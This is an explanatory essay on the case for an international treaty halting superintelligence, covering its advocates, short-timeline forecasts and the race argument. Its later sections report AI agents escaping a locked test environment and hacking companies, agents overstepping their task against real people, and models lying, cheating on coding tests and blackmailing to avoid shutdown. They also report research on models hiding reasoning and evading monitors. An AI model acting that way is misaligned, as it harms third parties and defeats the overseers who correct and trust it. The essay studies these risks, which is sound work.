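# The case for an international halt on superintelligence, argued from short timelines

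## Who is calling for an international halt, and what is their argument?

An international halt on superintelligence would be a binding agreement between governments banning anyone, in any country, from building AI substantially better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The most widely signed call for something like this is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its single sentence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. A short accompanying paragraph lists the concerns behind the Statement, which range from people losing their economic value and liberties to human extinction.

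The signatories are unusual mostly for their political range. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Other signatories include Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti; two evangelical leaders; and Prince Harry.

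Well over 100,000 people have signed the Statement, but the published counts don't support a more precise figure. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on launch day, and Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, soon reported over 50,000 in its newsletter, and by the end of October the Future of Life Institute had almost 65,000. After that the figures disagree. The Statement's own site has shown 71,390, which is probably an early count because it is so close to October's. The home page of the campaign group PauseAI has shown more than 110,000, and the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters has shown 134,015. That last figure is the highest and most recent, but it was the same in February and June 2026, so the counter may have stopped updating.

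The Statement contains almost no policy detail. It names no treaty, inspection or penalty, and it doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus or which country's public would have to agree. According to the Center for AI Safety, the policy analyst Dean Ball and others immediately pointed out the lack of detail and added that a moratorium would be hard to carry out. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus gives people a reason to work out the details.

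Signatories disagree about whether the Statement calls for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. On his reading, a developer who could show that its system was safe would presumably be free to continue. Some signatories would surely object to a treaty with inspectors and sanctions, so the signature count is a poor measure of support for an enforced international halt. A much smaller group has argued in detail for that more specific proposal.

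### The advocates

The oldest of the groups is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. They fear this would happen through misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept.

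In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty that supplies most of what the Statement lacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text, with commentary and precedents for each part. The treaty would start with the United States and China, and other countries would join later. Its fifteen articles, outlined in MIRI's *Summary*, would cap the computing power used to train an AI system, monitor AI chips, restrict some research, and provide for inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force. The caps are set in FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total in a training run measures how much computing went into the model. Scher and colleagues don't expect anyone to adopt the text soon. They offer it as an end goal, to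 be reached in stages that start with much smaller commitments.

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, has been the main organization collecting signatures. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* records 31,810 signatures for it. Elon Musk signed, but no leading lab paused. The letter was addressed to companies, whereas the 2025 Statement calls for a prohibition, which only governments can impose, and sets no duration or technical threshold.

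The institute's own programme is also less treaty-centred than MIRI's. After world leaders discussed AI at the United Nations in September 2026, the institute's president called on every country to license AI companies, make them and their executives liable for harm, and bar from its market any company that fails basic safety requirements (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). The statement also calls for a halt, but only for "the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement", where AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, in a loop.

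The campaign group PauseAI (2024) kept GPT-4 as the threshold and proposed a treaty, to be signed by all UN member states, that would set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would have to approve large training runs before they began. The pause would last until developers know how to build systems above that threshold safely and keep them under democratic control. If the safety problem cannot be solved, PauseAI says nobody should ever train them.

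ControlAI, founded and led by Andrea Miotti, lobbies legislators. In *Superintelligent AI*, it says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries and has the support of over 125 in the UK and 30 in Canada. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, describes a September 2026 letter, published by ControlAI, that asked the British prime minister to back a bill against superintelligence and to use the UK's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. The government declined to support the bill. In the United States, Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported on a bill from the same month that would ban superintelligence permanently, which goes further than the Statement.

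Miotti also wrote the most compact case for a treaty, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), published in June in the online magazine *Persuasion*. Miotti wants the United States to first prohibit superintelligence at home, adopt a national policy of preventing it everywhere, and then build an international agreement on the "trust but verify" model of nuclear arms control.

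The groups overlap a good deal. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with American trade unions and religious bodies. The declaration, reproduced on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the Statement's prohibition but asks scientists to agree that superintelligence "can be done" safely, where the Statement has "will be done". The newer wording is easier to satisfy because it requires only that a safe method exist, even if a careless developer would skip it.

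### Where a halt would bite

Advocates define superintelligence (ASI) in slightly different ways. The Statement's context paragraph describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The Statement's press release uses "most" cognitive tasks, a threshold AI would reach sooner. ControlAI defines ASI by power instead of skill, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". These differences would matter a lot in drafting a legal ban, but they don't matter for most of the argument, because advocates all have in mind a system that people could not overrule if it worked against them.

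Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across all cognitive tasks, a lower bar than ASI. Scher and colleagues expect AGI to come first and want to stop before it, so a treaty "against superintelligence" would in practice stop work well short of superintelligence. Their reason is that an AGI able to automate AI research might, through recursive self-improvement, produce something substantially superhuman within months or a few years, perhaps faster than any government could react.

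A halt is a binding stop to work that advances AI towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI, such as chatbots, and companies could keep developing narrow systems, such as self-driving cars. A slowdown, or pacing, only limits how fast capabilities advance. Many prominent appeals of 2026 are for a slowdown, and their backers can easily be mistaken for supporters of a halt. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported that employees of the leading labs had asked the US government to help prepare for a slowdown. Team Human's petition *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Online video creators are promoting the petition, and the Center for AI Safety will deliver it to lawmakers.

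### The argument, premise by premise

The advocates phrase it differently and stress different parts, but the case for a halt comes down to six premises and a conclusion.

1. Superintelligence may arrive within years.
2. Nobody will know how to make it safe by then.
3. An unsafe superintelligence endangers everyone, whoever builds it.
4. One country stopping alone does not prevent it.
5. Governments can verify that the parties to an agreement are keeping it.
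6. The United States and China can both come to want such an agreement.

Therefore governments should agree on an international halt, verify it and enforce it.

The advocates' argument requires only that superintelligence may arrive soon. ControlAI says it could arrive before 2030. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2025 that it could come within five years, according to AFP's report on the Statement. Much of the worry about dates comes from recursive self-improvement, which would make past rates of progress a bad guide to future ones. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported that Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic had warned that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion".

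The safety argument starts with how developers make AI models. An automated training process sets the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody can read a goal off those numbers or write one into them by hand. Scher and colleagues also point to easier problems that remain unsolved. Users can still trick leading models into producing what their developers tried to block, and models cheat on tasks by exploiting loopholes, despite efforts to train this out of them. If developers can't fix these problems, the reasoning goes, they are unlikely to get a far more capable system right, which they may have to do on the first attempt. This extrapolates from small failures to a very large one, and Scher and colleagues say they are offering intuitions, not a full defence.

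Scher and colleagues think their case holds even if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong that extinction is the expected result, because a 10% chance would be enough. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10% or more, assuming AI that outperforms humans at every task. Most respondents put the chance below 10%, but 38% is still a lot of experts. Scher and colleagues also note that the nuclear industry guards against dangers hundreds of times less likely.

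The third premise makes the safety problem an international one. Most weapons help their owner and hurt the enemy, but a misaligned superintelligence would not favor the country that built it over any other. Miotti therefore argues that no country has an interest in anyone building one, including itself. This argument depends entirely on the claim that nobody knows how to make superintelligence obey. If somebody did, its owner would hold an enormous advantage, and it would matter very much who built it first. MIRI concedes that AI short of superintelligence brings real benefits and that states don't want to fall behind their rivals. Even if every government accepts the danger, each would like the others to stop while it continues a little further, which makes a halt a coordination problem.

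Stopping alone therefore achieves little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up with the American frontier in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause on the rest of the world, that might gain a couple of years. PauseAI says individual countries, above all the United States, should pause now anyway, but it doesn't expect them to give up their competitive advantage for long unless others do the same.

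The advocates argue that a halt could be verified because frontier AI is built on an industrial scale. It needs thousands of specialised chips. One American company, Nvidia, designs most of them, TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones in Taiwan, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that TSMC needs. The data centres that hold the chips use as much electricity as small cities and show up in satellite images. Research is harder to monitor, since it can happen on a whiteboard. Miotti also expects better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips to shrink the resources that superintelligence requires, possibly within a few years, until nobody could monitor them.

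The last premise is that governments will come to support a halt. Scher and colleagues accept that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to one, but they expect this to change once leaders understand the danger. Evidence since then that the American government will change its position is mixed at best. Aguirre noted that at the United Nations in September 2026, dozens of leaders called for urgent action while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Miotti's reply to such discouragement is that people once thought nuclear non-proliferation was hopeless too, and no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it concerns only the use of nuclear weapons, which nine states went on to build, while a halt has to prevent anyone from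 building superintelligence.

Even if we grant all six premises, the conclusion also requires a value judgement and a willingness to act. The value judgement is that avoiding the risk justifies the drawbacks of a halt. Scher and colleagues list some of these themselves, including the loss of useful AI capabilities and of America's technological lead. Willingness to act matters because inspectors can expose AI development that a party hides from the others, but exposure won't stop a government that openly breaks the agreement or never joined it. Somebody would have to stop that government, and the risks of trying also count against a halt.

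The premise that stopping alone fails is the least contested. People who want their own country to build superintelligence first rely on it just as heavily, and many of them also think superintelligence is close. There is more dispute, including among AI researchers, about whether developers will know how to control it. Someone who fully shares MIRI's fears can still reject a treaty because they think cheating would go undetected or that Beijing would never sincerely want one. The case for a halt is most open to challenge on verification and on the intentions of the two governments, especially China's.

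## How soon do they expect superintelligence, and how much depends on the date?

None of the groups calling for a halt bases its case on a particular year. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI writes that it would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within the next year or two, and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. Scher and colleagues call the date hard to predict. They cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research run from 2028 to 2033, and they think superintelligence could follow within months or a few years. Those dates would put superintelligence between 2028 and the late 2030s, but the real range is wider, because a median is only the date by which an expert thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

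The best-known forecast is narrower, and its history shows how unreliable a single date can be. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent, all by the end of 2027. Even at launch, most of them expected it to take longer. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and other team members' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by one of the co-authors. The post suggested treating the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed.

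In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team had pushed back its forecast for autonomous AI coding to the early 2030s and its horizon for superintelligence to 2034. A month later Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

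The forecasts then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind the scenario, moved Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A much bigger shift came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They are among the advocates of a halt, since they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

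In ten months, the team went from expecting superintelligence in 2034 to thinking something close to it might well arrive by the end of 2027, though the two milestones differ a little. The biggest reason was one report on a single company, discussed below. Less than three months before, the chance of AI speeding up progress as much as they now think it does was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. They offer some possible explanations for the model's error but reach no firm conclusion. They deserve credit for publishing all this, but it's hard to put much confidence in the latest date when the previous one lasted a few months.

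Forecasts from people who aren't campaigning for a halt cover a similar range. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is likely if existing trends hold for another year or two. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, included a simple model in its informal research updates, *Notes*, in February 2026 that predicts 99% automation of AI research in around 2032. The sceptical blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027.

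### From automated research to superintelligence

Most of these dates are for the automation of AI research, which is not yet superintelligence. The usual argument that superintelligence would follow quickly appears in a reply to a sceptic on Interconnects, an AI newsletter. It starts from the point where AI has automated the engineering side of research. Human researchers working without AI might then need about five years to build AI that can do all of AI research. If using AI made their research go five times as fast, they would need one year, and the resulting systems would speed up the next stage further. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, many years of progress at the current rate happen in months.

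MIRI adds reasons to doubt that AI would stay at human level for long. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match of the board game Go against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. Go is a favourable example, though, because a program can play itself endlessly and the winner is always clear, and very little scientific or political work is like that.

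There are three main reasons to expect a slower step. Computing power is limited, and a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. Experiments also take time, since the only way to find out whether an idea improves a large model may be to train one. And some tasks are hard to automate. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people still did the other 20% at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast, however good the AI became at its share. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's researchers use AI, likewise predicts that the least automatable tasks will take up more of researchers' effort and that computing power may become more of a constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

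Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, also argues that an AI that is superhuman at AI research might still need data from other fields to become superhuman at those, and that collecting the data could be slow. People who expect superintelligence late usually dispute that superhuman AI research would quickly lead to superhuman ability in other fields, and evidence that AI research is speeding up doesn't bear on that question.

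Superintelligence could still follow from automated research, but these points bear on whether that step would take months or many years, which matters a great deal to the case for a halt.

### The evidence of late 2026

OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is a company target rather than an independent forecast, although OpenAI met the previous one on schedule by its own measurements.

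OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding for inference, the process of running a finished model. In the September data, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

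These numbers measure success at tasks that researchers chose to hand over. In the September account, an AI classifier judged success, and the company left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Researchers presumably hand over tasks they expect the agents to complete, which would make the agents look more capable than they are. They probably also hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. A doubled success rate also doesn't mean that research goes twice as fast.

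*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the same data to argue against the short forecasts. METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon", is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given reliability. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI saw on its own real work with the same models, and 41 times longer than Google's internal figure. For the best models of September, the extrapolation gives about 27 hours, while Naam's central estimate for OpenAI's real work is about 12 minutes. The gap also grew between June and October. Critics have suggested that some of the real tasks were impossible for anyone and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the others. Both could be true, but they would have to account for a very large gap. Naam's figures are probably the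 best evidence that benchmark trends overstate how close AI is to working alone.

The evidence from Anthropic points the other way. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, staffing, computing budgets and employee surveys. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR's report led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecast. But the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found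 most informative, so outsiders can't check the central estimate.

Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, now suspects that part of the acceleration came from extra computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but computing power for experiments is budgeted separately. If Tadepalli is right, some of the acceleration that looks like AI improving AI is the result of higher spending, and will continue only as long as the spending does.

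The third piece of evidence is that pretraining loss has been falling faster. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November OpenAI published the loss for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that log-perplexity, the form of loss OpenAI used, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity now falls by about 14% a year, compared with about 2% before.

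This doesn't mean that AI is getting better seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from something other than lower loss. The test set was also small, and OpenAI's models don't all divide text into the same units, which may distort comparisons between older and newer models.

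The curve also doesn't show what caused the change. A forum user, gw (2026, in *gw's Shortform*), offers a mundane explanation that fits the public facts fairly well. In this explanation, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Another year of data might show whether this is right, because the fall should slow again once OpenAI has worked through its backlog, but continue or get steeper if AI is driving it.

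It's fairly safe to conclude that AI now speeds up AI research at the leading companies, though nobody outside them can say by how much. A confident forecast of superintelligence in 2027 needs much more than that, including a quick final step to superintelligence, for which there is no direct evidence. But the advocates assume only that superintelligence *may* arrive within years, and it has become hard to argue that the chance is negligible.

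### If it were three, ten or thirty years away

Suppose we knew that superintelligence would arrive in three years if nobody intervened. Scher and colleagues think alignment research is nowhere near ready and may need decades, so three more years wouldn't be enough. Governments would have to act on roughly the evidence they have now. Chip production would still be about as concentrated as it is today, which would help inspectors. The case for an immediate halt is strongest in this scenario, provided governments could conclude a treaty in time.

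If superintelligence is ten years away, the second premise, that nobody will know how to make it safe by then, is much less certain. Researchers would have a decade to study increasingly capable systems and might find methods that work, or strong evidence that no current method does. The case for waiting until the danger is better understood would also be stronger. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take, so early laws might have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers. Amodei now wants mandatory testing and government power to block unsafe models, but would hold back stronger measures until AI looks more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". That plan is reasonable if superintelligence is ten years away.

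But Amodei thinks powerful AI may be only a year or two away and still proposes the plan, while conceding that Congress can take several years to act. So a short timeline doesn't by itself lead someone to support a halt. Amodei's plan depends on dangers becoming apparent early enough for governments to respond, and MIRI assumes they won't.

The case for an early halt depends less on when superintelligence arrives than on how quickly it follows the automation of AI research. If it follows within months, the most convincing evidence of danger will appear only months before superintelligence does, whether that is in 2029 or 2056. A later date would then give governments more time before the danger seems urgent, but little time to act once it does. If the transition takes a decade, governments could watch AI take over research and still have years to negotiate. Someone who expects superintelligence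 to arrive late but suddenly therefore has more reason to support an early halt than someone who expects it sooner but gradually.

If superintelligence is thirty years away, the case for stopping now is weak. Ordinary research might find a way to control it by then, and a halt that began today would give up decades of benefits to prevent something that wasn't about to happen. The halt would also have to last through many changes of government before it prevented anything. There would still be a case for *some* halt, because most of the other premises don't depend on the date. If nobody knew how to control a superintelligence by 2055, building one then would endanger everyone as much as building one in 2029, and one country stopping alone would still not be enough.

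The premise about verification is an exception, because verification may get harder with time. Scher and colleagues argue that the longer governments wait, the more likely AI hardware is to spread and bottlenecks in the chip supply chain are to loosen. Better algorithms would also make training cheaper. By 2050, powerful chips might be widespread, and far more people might know how to use them.

How serious this problem is depends on why superintelligence is thirty years away. If it needs vastly more computing power than anyone has today, the sites that could build it will be enormous and easy to find. If it needs an idea that nobody has had yet, that idea could come in any year, and a system built on it might run on chips that are already in thousands of buildings. The second case is much more worrying, and it gives even people with long timelines a reason to register and track chips now,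 while few companies make them, and leave the decision to stop for later. This would keep a halt possible while imposing a small fraction of its burden.

### Forecasts that failed

The argument so far has assumed a known date, but nobody knows the date. An obvious objection to the advocates is that earlier warnings did not come true. Labs have trained many systems beyond the limit proposed in the 2023 open letter, and no catastrophe followed. Individual forecasters have also had to scale back their expectations. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps enough for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. AI did not reach that level, and progress was maybe 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

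The objection has some force, but less than it seems to. The 2023 letter asked for a precaution, and the absence of a disaster doesn't show that the precaution was foolish. Forecasters have also erred in the other direction, as the AI Futures Project did when its model gave low odds to the acceleration the group now sees. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts now thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. Errors in both directions are a reason to distrust precise dates, including distant ones.

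Advocates reply that uncertainty about the date favours stopping early. If governments knew the date, they could benefit from AI progress until shortly before it and then stop. Since they don't know it, each year they wait might be the last in which stopping is possible.

As a rough calculation, suppose superintelligence is equally likely to arrive at any moment, with an average wait of *T* years. The chance that it arrives within the next year is then 1 − e^(−1/*T*), or about 28% for three years, 10% for ten and 3% for thirty. If its arrival carries a 10% chance of extinction, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable, waiting a year to halt adds an extinction risk of about 2.8%, 1% or 0.3%. Going from three years to thirty therefore makes the case for stopping this year almost ten times weaker, but still leaves about one chance in 300 that everyone dies.

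The calculation favors the advocates in two ways. It assumes that a halt would work and would carry no dangers of its own. It also spreads the probability evenly across the years, though most people who expect superintelligence in thirty years don't think there is a 3% chance of it next year. Someone who is sure that it can't arrive before 2040 loses nothing by waiting, at least by this calculation. The reply therefore can't rest only on not knowing when superintelligence will arrive, because the same argument would have justified stopping computer science in 1970. It also needs reasons to think that an early arrival is a realistic possibility. The evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic provides some, though it is far from enough to establish a date.

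Naming a year also carries a political risk. If humans are still leading AI research at the end of 2027, opponents will quote the November forecast for a long time, and governments may listen less the next time. MIRI's vague range is less exciting than *AI 2027*, but that outcome would not refute it or most of the argument for a halt.

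## Why does the same forecast lead them to a halt and not to a national race?

Many people expect superintelligence as soon as MIRI does and conclude that their own country should build it first. The best-known argument for this view is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

In one of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that the first country to get superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, because billions of automated scientists could fit a century of weapons development into less than a decade. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed over 3,000 tanks while losing 31. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. A dictatorship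 with such a lead could impose its will abroad and use perfectly obedient robot police to stay in power permanently at home. China could catch up by building more power plants and data centres than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. He concludes that the democracies have to get there first, preferably by about two years. That lead would let them slow down at dangerous moments and then offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting non-proliferation.

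Aschenbrenner calls the idea of a treaty "fanciful". The arms control of the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones would have changed little. A world with no warheads would be much less stable, since the first country to rebuild a few could dominate everyone else. A halt on superintelligence looks more like that world. If a few months of secret work could give a country a permanent advantage, the temptation to cheat, and the fear that others will, might be too great for any agreement to last.

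A more recent version comes from Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026. It argues that tighter controls on chip exports could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed from that position. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce just 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Three weeks later, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A company can evidently want both a lead and the option to stop, at least if it expects to be ahead.

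Advocates of a halt accept much of this. They agree that superintelligence may be near, and Scher and colleagues write that an *aligned* one might give its owner unrivalled economic, military and technological power. *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024), by the Future of Life Institute's policy director, disputes Aschenbrenner's politics, arguing that cooperation with China serves American interests much better than an adversarial strategy. But the main disagreement is about whether the winner of a race would control the superintelligence it had built.

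Aschenbrenner's companion essay, *Superalignment*, also calls control an unsolved technical problem, but a solvable one. Researchers would "muddle through" by first aligning systems somewhat smarter than people, partly by using AI assistants to help check those systems' work, and then having those systems work out how to align much smarter ones. Aschenbrenner expects this to be extremely tense and thinks it might require a delay of perhaps six months at a critical point. MIRI thinks alignment may need decades. A two-year lead would cover a six-month delay but would be almost useless if alignment takes decades, so two people can agree about China and still disagree about whether to race.

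### Why the winner might lose control

Nobody can write goals into a model by hand, so the standard way to shape its behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. This works only if people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented, where a human reviewer could not tell whether the code contained hidden security flaws.

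Training on long tasks adds another problem. Suppose a developer trains a model to run a business and rewards it for making money. Fraud sometimes makes money, so the model may learn to commit it. The developer can penalise only the fraud that someone notices, so the training may favour fraud that goes unnoticed. This example also comes from Aschenbrenner, and MIRI would dispute little of it.

Developers also can't check the result by looking inside the model. Researchers can find some patterns in a model's weights that go with particular inputs or outputs, but Scher and colleagues say nobody can tell with any certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in a situation unlike its training. Good behaviour in tests is therefore mainly evidence of how a model will behave in similar situations. No developer can safely test what a superintelligence would do if it had the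 chance to overrule everyone.

The argument needs further steps to reach extinction. MIRI claims that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that it would be able to act on them. It might then kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of using the world for something else. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, which is an enormous risk but implies that humanity would probably survive. The general worry about controlling a superintelligence is much better supported than MIRI's near-certainty of extinction.

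Several incidents in 2026 support the general worry. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies. According to Axios, they were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the institute had given the agents internet access, which they misused in a small number of runs. In September OpenAI published six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

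In both cyber incidents, people had set the agents to work on hacking, and the agents went further than anyone intended. None of this amounts to an AI seeking power for its own sake, but MIRI's argument doesn't depend on malice, only on systems pursuing an objective past the limits their developers had in mind. These agents did so while some of the world's most safety-conscious organisations were running them.

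AISI's evidence on oversight is probably more important than any single incident. Developers can't guarantee how an agent will behave, so they commonly have another AI model monitor its actions, its written reasoning or both, and block anything harmful. In December Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported for AISI that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Recent models that testers told to escape weak simulated sandboxes more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

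In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to stop "thinking out loud" during an intelligence explosion, and considered readable reasoning a great help until then. It now seems to be becoming less helpful before the explosion has properly started. However, the findings concern what models can hide, and a model that can deceive a monitor may not tend to do so.

At least one government has begun to talk this way. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself in ways people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He proposed international guardrails, including independent checks on developers, but not a ban.

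### The evidence that alignment works

The best case against MIRI's pessimism comes from people who train the models. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes that he was nervous in early 2025, when heavily trained models lied, cheated on coding tests and, in experiments, blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then measured misbehaviour with automated audits, in which one AI model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. Misbehaviour fell substantially between the Claude models of May 2025 and those of November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well.

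Leike was most impressed that it took only some example data, some training prompts and some adjustments to the reward to bring the kind of misbehaviour seen in the blackmail experiments down to essentially zero, where it stayed. One suspicion is that the models had merely learned to recognise tests. Anthropic found a dataset that was causing much of this awareness in one model, and removing it made the model both less aware of tests and better behaved. That is reassuring, although it is only one model and Anthropic was evaluating its own work.

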